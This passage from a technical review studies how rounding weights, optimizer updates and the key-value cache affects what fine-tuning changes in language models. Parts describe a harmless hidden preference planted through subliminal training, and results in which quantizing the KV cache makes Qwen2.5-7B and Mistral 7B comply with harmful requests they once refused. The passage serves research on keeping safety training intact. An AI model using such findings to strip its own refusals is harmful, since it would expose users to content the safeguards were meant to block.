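where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results. If rounding had returned every weight to the rounded original, this would be 0. It was 0.998 for HQQ and 0.994 for NF4. Spread over billions of weights, the delta typically amounted to only about 0.00007 per weight. Changes that small can survive because the weights start at scattered positions between grid values.

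The measure is less reassuring than a figure above 99 percent suggests. Write E_s for the student's rounding error and E_b for the original model's. Then

d_Q = d + E_s − E_b,

and the measure falls only if E_s − E_b points against d. Among billions of weights, errors unrelated to the delta will be almost exactly at right angles to it. They can be much larger than the delta and change behaviour considerably while the measure stays near 1. So the result rules out wholesale erasure, but it does not show that rounding left the difference between the two models intact.

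Masud and Shefa also taught two models the preference openly, using ordinary text that mentioned pandas. To match the other students, they stopped this training when the models gave "panda" a probability of about 51 percent. Across the 8-bit and 4-bit formats, R ranged from 0.98 to 1.19 for the openly taught preference and from 0.27 to 1.40 for the hidden one, a range about five times as wide. NF4, which removed most of the hidden preference, left the open one unchanged. With reversed and shuffled errors, the hidden preference varied only about two and a half times as much as the open one.

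Subliminal training took 342 steps to reach the strength that open training reached in 9, and it changed the weights more. The size of the delta could explain the difference in stability, so the result doesn't show that hidden learning is fragile in itself. But the smaller delta was the more stable one, which doesn't fit a simple rule that rounding erases the smallest changes. A direct lesson about pandas may produce a compact change that strongly affects the relevant answers, while long training on numbers may affect them only through many weak and indirect connections. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiment covers only one harmless preference in one model.

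Another result shows that a behaviour can weaken even when its delta is intact. Training had not changed the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into probabilities for each token. When the pair rounded only this layer to 3 bits, leaving every weight that carried the preference in 16 bits, the students' probability of "panda" fell to between 41 and 42 percent, while the controls stayed near 17 percent.

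### Refusals lost without rounding any weights

The same thing can happen with the temporary values that a model stores while it writes. A language model's attention layers turn every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce a new token, the model compares the current token with all the earlier keys to decide how much of each value to use. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would be very slow, so the software keeps them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and can take up most of the memory in long conversations, so many operators round its numbers to 8 bits or fewer.

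In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B running in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They kept the weights in 16 bits.

| Format of the key-value cache | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| FP16 | 99% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 93% |
| FP8 E5M2 | 69% |

E5M2 rounds numbers to values spaced twice as far apart as those in E4M3. The test is small and covers only one model, but a 30-point drop is far too large to be chance.

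Qwen2.5-7B is unusually sensitive to a rounded cache, and rounding damaged more than its refusals. With the cache in a simulated 8-bit integer format, the share of instruction-following tests it passed fell from 69.5 to 59.9 percent. In a 6-bit format, its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, which means the model had largely stopped working. Other models were much more robust. With a simulated 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.4 percent of harmful requests, slightly more than the 93.1 percent it refused with a 16-bit cache.

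Mistral 7B is the paper's main example of a loss that perplexity fails to reveal. With a 4-bit cache, perplexity rose by only 3 percent, but the model complied with 15.2 percent of the requests it had previously refused, or about 50 of the 520 requests tested. Yet the overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 percent, or by 6 requests, so the model must have begun to refuse about 44 requests that it had previously answered. Xu and colleagues describe this as a loss of alignment. It could equally be the kind of two-way instability that Kaya found in 8-bit copies, though the individual failures would still matter to anyone who relied on the original refusals.

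The cache experiments changed no weights, so the entire weight delta from post-training was still there when the refusals disappeared. A drop in refusals after quantization is therefore not enough to show that rounding erased a delta, particularly if the operator rounded the cache as well as the weights. Xu and colleagues also restored the refusals without changing the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing 90.3 percent of the harmful requests it had refused before. When they kept the cache of the first two of its 28 layers in 16 bits, that figure fell to 1.9 percent.

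## Does the optimizer keep a full-precision copy? Evidence from preference tuning

Whether rounding destroys a small weight change depends first on when the rounding happens. A trainer with FP32 master weights adds up all its updates, and the developer rounds the total once, when saving the finished model, whereas a trainer without them rounds after every step. Preference tuning shows the difference clearly because it moves the weights so little.

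### How far preference tuning moves the weights

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much each training stage changed the weights of several open models whose developers published checkpoints from before and after each stage. The size of each change, or delta, is its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the weights before that stage. Supervised fine-tuning of the Olmo-3 models produced deltas of 0.15 and 0.16. The DPO deltas were 100 to 400 times smaller, ranging from 0.0004 to 0.0014.

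A change of one thousandth of a weight is only a quarter to a half of the BF16 rounding threshold.

Such small changes can still affect a model's answers considerably. Shiromani's measure of this is leverage, which compares the effect of a delta with that of a random change of the same size. Let W be the weights before the training stage and d the delta. J is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the weights into changes in the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. If the weights move by a small fraction α of d, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is approximately

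½α² · Var(J d).

The variance runs over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. (Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its variance is zero.) Shiromani averages this over about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code, and divides by the squared size of the delta:

c(d) = ½ · E[Var(J d)] / (‖d‖ / ‖W‖)².

Leverage is then

ρ = c(d) / c(z),

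where z is a random change to the same weights and c(z) is an average over several draws. A leverage of 1 means that training changed the outputs no more than random noise of the same size would have.

| Training stage | Size of the delta | Leverage | Weights unchanged in the BF16 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining, Olmo-3 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo-3 | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 | 1% |
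| Reinforcement learning on the pretrained model, Olmo-3 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 | 53–72% |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO, Olmo-3 and Tülu-3 | 0.0007–0.0011 | 410–665 | 61–79% |
| DPO, Zephyr | 0.0014 | 378 | 26% |
| DPO, OLMo-2-1B | 0.00085 | 1,452 | 48% |
| DPO, Olmo-3 Think | 0.00038 | 3,304 | 79% |
| DPO, Olmo-3 Instruct | 0.00088 | 6,165 | 67% |
| DPO, Tülu-3 | 0.00084 | 22,570 | 76% |

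Most of this leverage comes from how the changes to different weights combine. When Shiromani kept the size of every entry in the Tülu-3 DPO delta but randomized the signs, the effect on the outputs fell by a factor of nearly 10,000. This fits the earlier calculation, in which thousands of small changes add up.

Leverage also depends on the training recipe. Shiromani tuned OLMo-2-1B with its developers' DPO recipe and with a plain one. At the same delta size, leverage was about 1,500 with the developers' recipe and between 237 and 311 with the plain one. Most of the difference came from combining a loss that corrects for answer length with a batch size of 128. Leverage measures how much the outputs change on ordinary text, but not whether the model has become more polite or more likely to refuse.

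### Rounding a finished delta to 16 bits

Developers usually release their models in BF16, so any weight that training moved by less than about half the gap between neighbouring BF16 values has the same value in the released files from before and after training. For this reason, between 67 and 79 percent of the entries are zero in the Tülu-3 DPO delta and both Olmo-3 DPO deltas. The Tülu-3 figure is 76 percent, and *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same figure for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3 model and 88 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one.

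To measure the effect of this rounding, Shiromani ran the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B twice from its published starting point, with the data in a different order each time. Each run used 378,301 preference pairs, 2,955 optimizer steps and FP32 master weights. The runs reached leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452 for the released model. Rounding the results to BF16 returned about 48 percent of the weights to their starting values, the same share as in the released model, but changed leverage by only 3 percent.

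Leverage measures the delta's effect per unit of size, so it would stay the same even if rounding halved every entry. Size therefore has to be checked separately. The released delta, which had gone through the same rounding, was less than 1 percent smaller than the FP32 deltas from the two new runs. Rounding therefore preserved both the delta's size and its effect per unit of size.

The result covers one 1-billion-parameter model, where about half of the weights returned to their starting values. In larger models the share was up to 79 percent, but nobody outside the developers has the FP32 versions. Shiromani instead deleted more of the small entries from the released deltas. Leverage in the DPO deltas stayed within about 10 percent of its original value until roughly 90 percent of the entries were zero. But the deltas also shrank, and raising the share of zeros in the OLMo-2-1B delta from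 48 to 75 percent reduced its size from 0.00085 to 0.00060. The KL divergence grows with leverage times the square of the size, so this delta's effect on the outputs fell by about 45 percent even though its leverage rose slightly.

The deletion test probably overstates what a coarser format would remove, because deleting entries is harsher than rounding them. Rounding erases changes slightly smaller than half the gap between representable values, but it enlarges changes slightly larger than that, and the two errors partly cancel.

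### Writing every update directly to 16-bit weights

Some trainers never accumulate weight changes in full precision. A common setup loads the model in BF16 and turns on the trainer's mixed-precision option. This option does not create an FP32 copy of weights that are already in BF16, so the optimizer writes each update directly to the 16-bit values.

Other developers leave out the full-precision copy to save memory. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) measured the memory needed to train one block of a 6.7-billion-parameter model, counting its weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages. The block needed 1.51 GiB in BF16 and 3.02 GiB in FP32. All 32 blocks would need about 48 GiB in BF16 or 97 GiB in FP32, and the FP32 total is more than an 80 GB chip can hold.

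Shiromani compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. Each run lasted 600 steps and used the same data and starting weights. The table shows the DPO runs. Its last column combines the published sizes and leverages to estimate how much more the outputs changed (in KL divergence) with master weights than without them.

| Learning rate | Weights that stayed the same with direct BF16 writes | Size of the delta, direct BF16 writes | Size of the delta, FP32 master weights | Change in outputs, master weights relative to direct writes |
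|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.000023 | 0.00032 | about 1,900 times |
| 0.000005 | 91% | 0.00059 | 0.0029 | about 33 times |
| 0.00005 | 37% | 0.017 | 0.030 | about 4 times |

Supervised fine-tuning left similar shares of weights unchanged, ranging from 36 to 46 percent across runs at the highest learning rate. Almost every weight changed when the optimizer kept master weights in FP32.

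Training without a full-precision copy can also distort comparisons between training methods. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compares a new method of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, with a standard one. The new method seemed to do worse on the task, but it had trained in BF16 without a master copy, while the standard method had kept an FP32 copy. When the standard method also trained without the copy, its score fell from 0.187 to 0.143, which accounted for the gap.

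### Why rounding once loses less

Rounding a finished model moves each weight by at most half a cell, however long the training lasted. Without master weights, rounding can discard a similar amount at every step, which is why the weight of 0.02 in the earlier example never moves in BF16.

Direct writes also limit which weights training can change. A step of one learning rate η can move a BF16 weight only if the weight's magnitude is below a threshold between 256η and 512η, whatever its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.000005, this excludes every weight above about 0.0026. Training can then change only the small weights, and the resulting delta is less effective for its size. Shiromani found that leverage was 1.8 to 7.3 times lower with direct writes than with master weights for deltas of the same size.

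A finished delta can lose many entries because so many of them contribute to the same change in the outputs. Shiromani showed this by deleting entries at random and enlarging the rest to compensate. For the reinforcement-learning delta of OLMo-2-1B, deleting half the entries caused an error equal to 0.2 percent of the delta's effect on the outputs. The error rose to 2 percent when 90 percent of the entries were deleted, and to 22 percent when 99 percent were deleted. The method worked much less well on deltas from supervised fine-tuning, where it had failed by the time 90 percent of the entries were deleted.

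Rounding does not affect entries at random, so it could still damage a particular behaviour more than the average output. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that BF16 rounding erased changes spread thinly over many weights but preserved concentrated ones.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

The large number of unchanged weights first attracted attention in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* covers 12 released models trained with reinforcement learning or preference tuning, in which 50 to 88 percent of the weights had not changed. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent. Within a single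 model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, the supervised stage left 0.6 percent unchanged and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5 percent.

One could conclude that reinforcement learning adjusts only a small part of the network. But Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. They trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with FP32 master weights and a learning rate of 0.000003. After any one step, about 99 percent of the BF16 values were the same as before. After eight steps, more than 98 percent still were. The master weights continued to move, however, and over a full run many of them eventually reached a new BF16 value. (The copy of the model that generates the training text sees only these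 rounded values.)

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation, because the software they used keeps the optimizer's values in FP32. In their account, the larger updates in reinforcement learning consistently fall on the same parts of a given model. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. For pairs of these models, they divided the number of weights in one block of the network that had changed in both by the number that had changed in either. The average was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

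Rounding could also explain some of that overlap. Small weights change most easily in BF16, so the same ones would tend to change in every run. An unchanged value in a BF16 file means that the total change to the weight was too small to register, not that training had no effect on it. Such values are common after preference tuning and reinforcement learning but rare after supervised fine-tuning.

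### Robot policies trained without a precise copy

The clearest evidence that lost updates harm behaviour comes from robotics. Singh studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In 9 of 12 open-source codebases, a default or documented recipe trained BF16 weights without an FP32 copy. Five of these trained only small added matrices, at learning rates high enough for typical updates to change the weights. The other four trained full weight matrices, where many updates would be lost.

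Singh fine-tuned two models, SmolVLA (about 100 million trainable weights) and π0.5 (about 4 billion), on demonstrations of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up objects. The runs being compared used the same data and learning rate and differed only in how they stored the weights. Each trained model then made 500 attempts at the tasks.

| Model and learning rate | Success, most weights in BF16 without a copy | Success, FP32 weights |
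|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In checks every 100 steps, rounding had erased at least 79 percent of the updates to the BF16 weights. At SmolVLA's lower learning rate, it had erased at least 96 percent.

Training loss was a poor indicator of the damage. At the lower learning rate, π0.5 succeeded on 5 percent of attempts without the full-precision copy and 81 percent with it, but the final losses were 0.25 and 0.19. Loss fell in both runs, so a developer who watched only the loss might have concluded that both had worked.

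The results at the default learning rates better indicate how much omitting the copy matters in practice, because the runs at the lower rates were short and even the models with FP32 weights had not finished learning. Part of SmolVLA's 10-point gap came from executing 50 movements at a time without a new observation. When Singh retrained the default models and had them replan after every 10 movements, success was 88.4 percent without the copy and 92.6 percent with it. These experiments support the mechanism, but they used supervised imitation and only two or three runs per setting, so they don't show how much omitting the copy would degrade a language model's preferences.

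### Compensating with a higher learning rate

Singh compared the two kinds of storage at the same learning rate. But if rounding removes most small updates, training without a master copy behaves much like training at a lower learning rate, and a developer may be able to compensate by raising the rate. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They trained only the last k blocks of a model and searched for the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss in supervised fine-tuning and DPO (on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters) or the highest reward in reinforcement learning (on an 8-billion-parameter model).

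With FP32 master weights, the best learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/k. With direct BF16 writes, it was roughly proportional to 1/√k. Their explanation starts from the amount by which one step reduces the loss, which is approximately

η · D · φ(η).

Here η is the learning rate, D is the improvement the update would bring per unit of learning rate without rounding, and φ is the fraction of that improvement that survives rounding. Each block contributes about equally, so D grows in proportion to k. They assume the best learning rate keeps the improvement per step about the same however many blocks they train.

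With master weights, φ is 1, so kη has to stay constant and η falls as 1/k. With direct BF16 writes, φ is proportional to η over the range that matters, so halving the learning rate halves both the length of each step and the number of weights that move. The improvement is then proportional to kη², and η falls as 1/√k. Chen and colleagues found the same 1/√k rule when they kept the gradients and Adam's averages in FP32 but still wrote the weights in BF16, so the weight writes were responsible.

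The gap between the best learning rates with and without master weights is largest in DPO. For all 16 blocks of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best rate was about 0.00000017 with master weights and 0.0000054 with direct BF16 writes, or 32 times as high. For supervised fine-tuning of a similar model, the ratio was about 6. A DPO learning rate taken from a recipe with master weights may therefore have hardly any effect when used without them.

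However, direct writing can do nearly as well at its own best learning rate. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to write programs and chose the learning rate separately for each kind of storage. The rate they chose for direct BF16 writes was eight times as high.

| Weights trained | Test | Direct BF16 writes | FP32 master weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | HumanEval | 64.0% | 64.0% |
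| All blocks | HumanEval+ | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| Whole model | HumanEval | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Whole model | HumanEval+ | 59.1% | 59.8% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a difference of 0.6 points is one problem. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, the highest rewards were also comparable. Singh cites another experiment, on a 187-million-parameter language model. With BF16 weights, the model did better than with an FP32 copy at a learning rate of 0.0002, but worse at 0.0001 and 0.00005.

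These results show that post-training can work without master weights. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because for DPO Chen and colleagues compared learning rates by the loss on preference pairs and did not test how the tuned models behaved. Shiromani's runs suggest that the higher learning rate restores much of the effect. By the calculation in the table above, DPO with direct writes at a learning rate of 0.000005 changed the outputs about half as much as DPO with master weights at 0.0000005. But it did so mostly by changing small weights, and even an equal amount of change would not guarantee the same behaviour.

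Raising the learning rate also has limits. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, which used master weights, reinforcement learning became unstable above about 0.000005. Chen and colleagues found that the more blocks they trained, the more steeply the loss rose once the learning rate passed its best value. A developer without a master copy therefore has to search for the right rate again, and can easily mistake a failed search for a weak training method.

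### Stochastic rounding and compensated sums

Stochastic rounding avoids the problem without an extra copy, and it successfully replaced 32-bit weights in most of Zamirai and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues repeated their supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B with BF16 weights, changing only the rounding rule. The best learning rate then followed the 1/k rule and dropped to the level they had found with master weights. This is strong evidence that round-to-nearest causes the difference, rather than some other property of 16-bit training. They did not repeat the test for DPO or reinforcement learning.

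A compensated sum, or Kahan sum, instead saves whatever rounding removes. Alongside each weight w, the optimizer keeps a remainder r, which starts at zero. For each new update u, it calculates

w′ = Q(w + r + u)

r′ = (w + r + u) − w′,

where Q rounds to BF16 and the primes mark the new values. If the update is too small to change the weight, it stays in r, and the optimizer tries again at the next step with a slightly larger total. The remainder can itself be a BF16 number. It is far smaller than the weight, so its cells are far narrower, and it can record updates that the weight cannot. This takes 16 extra bits per weight, compared with 32 for a separate FP32 copy.

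One robotics codebase already stores such a remainder. Singh recommends both methods for developers who cannot keep an FP32 copy, but did not test either one. The closest test Singh cites used ternary models, whose weights can take only three values. In that test, simulated versions of both methods did about as well as FP32 training, though each setting was run only once.

Restoring the master copy is the simplest remedy if there is enough memory. For SmolVLA, this required changing one line of code and used less than 1 GB of memory. A learning rate chosen for BF16 weights may then be too high, because updates that used to disappear now change the weights. Singh mentions two reinforcement-learning experiments in which training collapsed after this switch when the learning rate was left unchanged, though each was a single run.

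### The missing test of one preference-tuning run in three formats

Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would repeat one preference-tuning run in BF16, FP8 and FP4 and compare how the three models behave. In the closest experiment, Dong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with 4-bit multiplications gave the same reward as BF16 but shorter answers. They rewarded correct mathematics, not preferred answers.

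Two comparisons of FP8 with BF16 come from supervised or continued training. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 160 billion further tokens. The loss curves were almost indistinguishable, and scores on reasoning tests were close. BF16 scored 17.91 and FP8 18.45 on one test, and BF16 scored 31.94 and FP8 29.48 on another. Verma fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model in both formats. The BF16 version scored 1.13 points higher on grade-school mathematics, but the FP8 version did better when the models reasoned at length before answering. In that mode both scored lower than before fine-tuning, but the BF16 score fell by 23.6 points and the FP8 score by only 10.8.

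To be useful, an experiment on preference tuning would have to separate the format used to store the weights from the format used for multiplication. If the optimizer wrote directly to E4M3 weights, an update equal to the learning rate could change only weights smaller than 16 to 32 times that rate. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is common for DPO, only weights below about 0.000016 could change, so almost all weights would stay the same. A run with 8-bit multiplications and FP32 master weights would not have this problem.

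It would also need several runs per format. Verma concluded from a single run that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 points higher on a mathematics exam when trained in BF16 than with its weights in 4-bit NF4. Over four runs of each, the NF4 version was 2.5 points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance on an exam of 30 questions.

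## Do the weights start on the grid they will be rounded to?

FP32 master weights can add up thousands of tiny updates, but a developer who releases the model in fewer bits still has to round the updated weights. How much of the change remains depends on where each weight was relative to the target format's grid before tuning. If the weights started exactly on grid values, rounding after a small change returns nearly all of them to those values. If they started scattered between grid values, the same small change is preserved on average, even though most weights round to the same value as they would have before tuning.

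### Why the starting position matters

Let s be the width of a cell, and suppose tuning moves a weight by d cells, a distance of d · s.

If the weight starts on a grid value, the nearest rounding boundaries are half a cell away, so rounding undoes any smaller change. The rounding error is then −d · s, the exact opposite of the change. This is true of every such weight, so the errors cannot cancel each other, however many weights contribute to a behaviour.

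Now suppose the weight starts a fraction φ of the way from one grid value to the next, with all fractions equally likely. The rounding boundary is at φ = 1/2. A small upward move carries the weight across only if φ was between 1/2 − d and 1/2. That range has width d, so the probability of crossing is d. A weight that crosses changes by a whole cell and any other weight does not change, so the average change is

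d · s + (1 − d) · 0 = d · s,

which is exactly the true move.

Stochastic rounding gives the same average by drawing a random number for each weight. Here the rounding rule is fixed, and the randomness comes from where the weights start. Engineers get a similar effect in audio and other signals by adding noise, called dither, before rounding. Yuan and Yuan (2026) argue in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that scattered weights act as their own dither, so small changes spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding.

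### A million weights that each move a hundredth of a cell

In released models, DPO typically changes a weight by 0.0009 of its value, which is about a hundredth of the width of an FP8 cell. If tuning moved a million weights up by that much, and all of them started on the FP8 grid, none of their rounded values would change.

If the weights start at scattered positions, each has a 1 percent chance of changing, so about 10,000 of the million change, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. Each change is one cell, so the rounded weights move by 10,000 cells in total, give or take 1 percent, which matches the true total of 10,000. For N weights the relative error is about 1/√(d · N), which Wang and Wang also derive for single steps of reinforcement learning.

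Yet the rounded delta looks very little like the true one. The true delta has a million entries of 0.01, so its length is √(1,000,000 × 0.01²), or 10 cells. The rounded delta has 10,000 entries of 1 and 990,000 zeros, so its length is 100 cells. Multiplying matching entries and adding up gives 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and the cosine similarity is

100 / (10 × 100) = 0.1.

In general it is √d, so it gets worse as the change gets smaller.

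| Measure | On-grid start | Scattered start |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded weights that change | 0 | about 10,000 (1%) |
| Length of the rounded delta, relative to the true delta | 0 | 10 |
| Cosine similarity with the true delta | undefined | 0.1 |
| Component along the true delta, relative to the true delta | 0 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |

Rounding seems to have erased 99 percent of the tuning if we count unchanged weights, and nearly all of it if we look at the cosine, but it seems to have made the change ten times as large if we look at the length. The component along the true delta, which equals the cosine times the relative length, shows whether the intended change is still there.

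Even a high value on that measure does not guarantee that the behaviour survives. The rounded delta also contains noise at right angles to the true delta, and here that noise is about ten times as long as the true delta (99 times its squared length). In the DPO deltas that Shiromani measured, the outputs responded 378 to 22,570 times as strongly to the trained change as to a random change of the same size. If rounding noise acts like a random change, its effect on the outputs would be about 0.4 percent of the tuning's effect for the delta with the highest ratio, and about 26 percent for the delta with the lowest. In Masud and Shefa's panda experiments, more than 99 percent of the delta remained along its original direction in both 4-bit copies, yet the preference grew stronger in one and weaker in the other.

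### Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model

The clearest examples of weights that start on the grid come from people who fine-tune a model that someone else has already rounded. They usually train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices, and then merge it into the model by converting the 4-bit weights to a more precise format, adding the adapter's contribution and rounding the sums back to 4 bits. The weights all start on the grid because they came from a 4-bit file.

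*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how merging an adapter into a model's weights affects accuracy. One task, Banking77, is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of Llama 3.1 8B got 49.2 percent right before fine-tuning. In one run, it got 93.6 percent right with the adapter kept separate and 54.5 percent after merging, a loss of 39 points.

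The table gives the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that remained after merging with each of three rounding methods. A negative number means the merged model did worse than the model before fine-tuning.

| Model and format | Task | Gain from tuning, in points | Kept with round-to-nearest | Kept with least squared error | Kept with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 43.8 | 15% | 13% | 94% |
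| Llama 3.1 8B, NVFP4 | News topics | 17.4 | 24% | 24% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 23.1 | −1% | 0% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 17.8 | 96% | 3% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | News topics | 18.5 | 86% | 9% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 35.4 | 94% | −10% | 98% |

The column for least squared error shows why a more careful search for scales does not help. Let Δ be the adapter's change to a block of weights W. The old block W is already a valid 4-bit block, so the search can always choose it, at a squared error of ‖Δ‖². A different 4-bit block W + D is a better choice only if

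⟨Δ, D⟩ > ½‖D‖².

This almost never happens, because the nearest alternatives are so far away compared with the size of Δ. Li and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks of the Llama model and found that the old block had the least squared error in 99.4 percent of them. The Tencent team's argument that minimizing error favours the base is therefore correct when the base is on the grid.

GPTQ avoids the problem because it rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Changes too small to alter one weight's rounded value can therefore build up in the remaining weights until one of them crosses a rounding boundary.

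### How a tiny change survived in MXFP4

The weights of the two MXFP4 models also started on the grid, but round-to-nearest kept most of the improvement because of how the scale is chosen. An MXFP4 scale must be a power of two, and the rounding software picks the smallest one that keeps the block's largest weight in range. The largest FP4 code is 6, so if a block's largest weight has that code and tuning moves it even slightly further from zero, the weight no longer fits and the scale doubles.

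This happened in 30.2 percent of the blocks in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Li and colleagues then merged the adapter into those blocks alone and got 89.6 percent accuracy, compared with 89.4 percent from merging it into every block. Merging it into only the other blocks gave 74.7 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

The doubled scale seems to preserve the tuning by putting many weights near the midpoint between two FP4 values. Doubling the scale halves every code. The codes 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which FP4 can represent. But the original codes 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25, each exactly halfway between two FP4 values, so even the smallest change from tuning determines which way they round. Rounding would then move many weights much further in the direction tuning had nudged them.

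The merged weights also changed a great deal for reasons unrelated to tuning. Over the whole model, the cosine similarity between the change in the rounded weights and the adapter's change was only 0.017. But the rounded weights moved farther in the direction of the adapter's change than that change alone would have moved them, and the model behaved almost as if it were still using the separate adapter. As in the million-weight example, the adapter's change can survive almost completely even when the cosine is near zero.

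The NVFP4 and MXFP4 models differ in size and design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the format. The two rounding methods on gpt-oss-120B make a better comparison because only the choice of scale differs. It remains unexplained why the merged Llama model kept 15 to 24 percent of the adapter's gain on three classification tasks, even though merging moved a sample of its NVFP4 weights by only about 1 percent of the adapter's change.

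Scale-QLoRA, the team's proposed method, avoids rounding the weights again by keeping every 4-bit code fixed and training only the block scales. It rounds the scales to their own format throughout training, so merging loses nothing.

### One adapter in three formats

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged the same adapter into two releases of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 model, one in BF16 and the other in a mix of FP8 and NVFP4. They kept the adapter very small because it was meant to correct small mistakes in long coding tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed. The median weight change was 1.5 percent of a BF16 cell, and only 2.6 percent of the weights moved by half a cell or more.

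| Format of the weights | Length of the rounded delta, relative to the true delta | Cosine similarity | Component along the true delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.24–0.28 | about 0.08–0.10 |
| FP8 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.11–0.14 | about 0.01–0.02 |
| NVFP4 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The last column multiplies the other two. In BF16 the cosine was more than twice the 0.1 in the million-weight example, but less than a tenth of the intended change survived because rounding shortened the delta. Rounding lengthens a small delta when the weights start at scattered positions, because the few weights that change move by a whole cell. It usually shortens the delta when the weights start on the grid. A developer can therefore get a first indication of where the weights started by comparing the delta's length before and after rounding, although rounding can also lengthen a delta from an on-grid start,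 as it did with the doubled MXFP4 scales.

In BF16, the share of the delta's length that survived grew from 7 percent after 5 training steps to 34 percent after 100. An adapter the team trained in the ordinary way on the same data kept the same share and lost most of its improvement on coding benchmarks after merging. The DPO deltas in the earlier experiments survived much better in BF16, probably because they were larger. They typically moved a weight by a quarter to a half of the threshold, whereas the median change here was about 3 percent of it.

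### A ternary model that lost its answer format

Rounding to an intermediate format can also undo fine-tuning, even if that format is much finer than the final one. Ternary models store each linear-layer weight as a code of −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a shared scale. During fine-tuning, the optimizer updates more precise master weights, and a master weight gets a nonzero code when its magnitude exceeds half the average magnitude. *Lost in the BF16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) examines the export procedures that three laboratories recommend for such models. All three round the master weights to BF16 before producing the final codes.

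The published master weights are in BF16, so they start on the BF16 grid. Suppose a weight starts 0.3 of a BF16 cell below the threshold between codes 0 and 1, and fine-tuning moves it up by 0.4 of a cell. Its code changes to 1. But the move is less than half a cell, so rounding to BF16 returns the weight to its starting value and its code to 0. In Falcon-E-1B-Base, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute, this rounding reversed 96.3 percent of the changes from 0 to a nonzero code.

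Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on grade-school mathematics at a learning rate of about 0.000003. They gave 512 answers a strict score, which counts only a number that follows a required marker, and a looser score, which counts the last number in the answer.

| Learning rate | Scoring | Before export | After export |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | Strict | 58.79% | 0.78% |
| 0.000003 | Last number | 58.79% | 47.07% |
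| 0.0005 (documented) | Strict | 15.82% | 16.21% |

The share of answers in the required format fell from 97.1 to 21.7 percent. Much of the drop in the strict score therefore seems to come from losing the answer format that fine-tuning had taught, rather than from worse mathematical ability. On the looser score, the exported model was still 23 points better than the model before fine-tuning.

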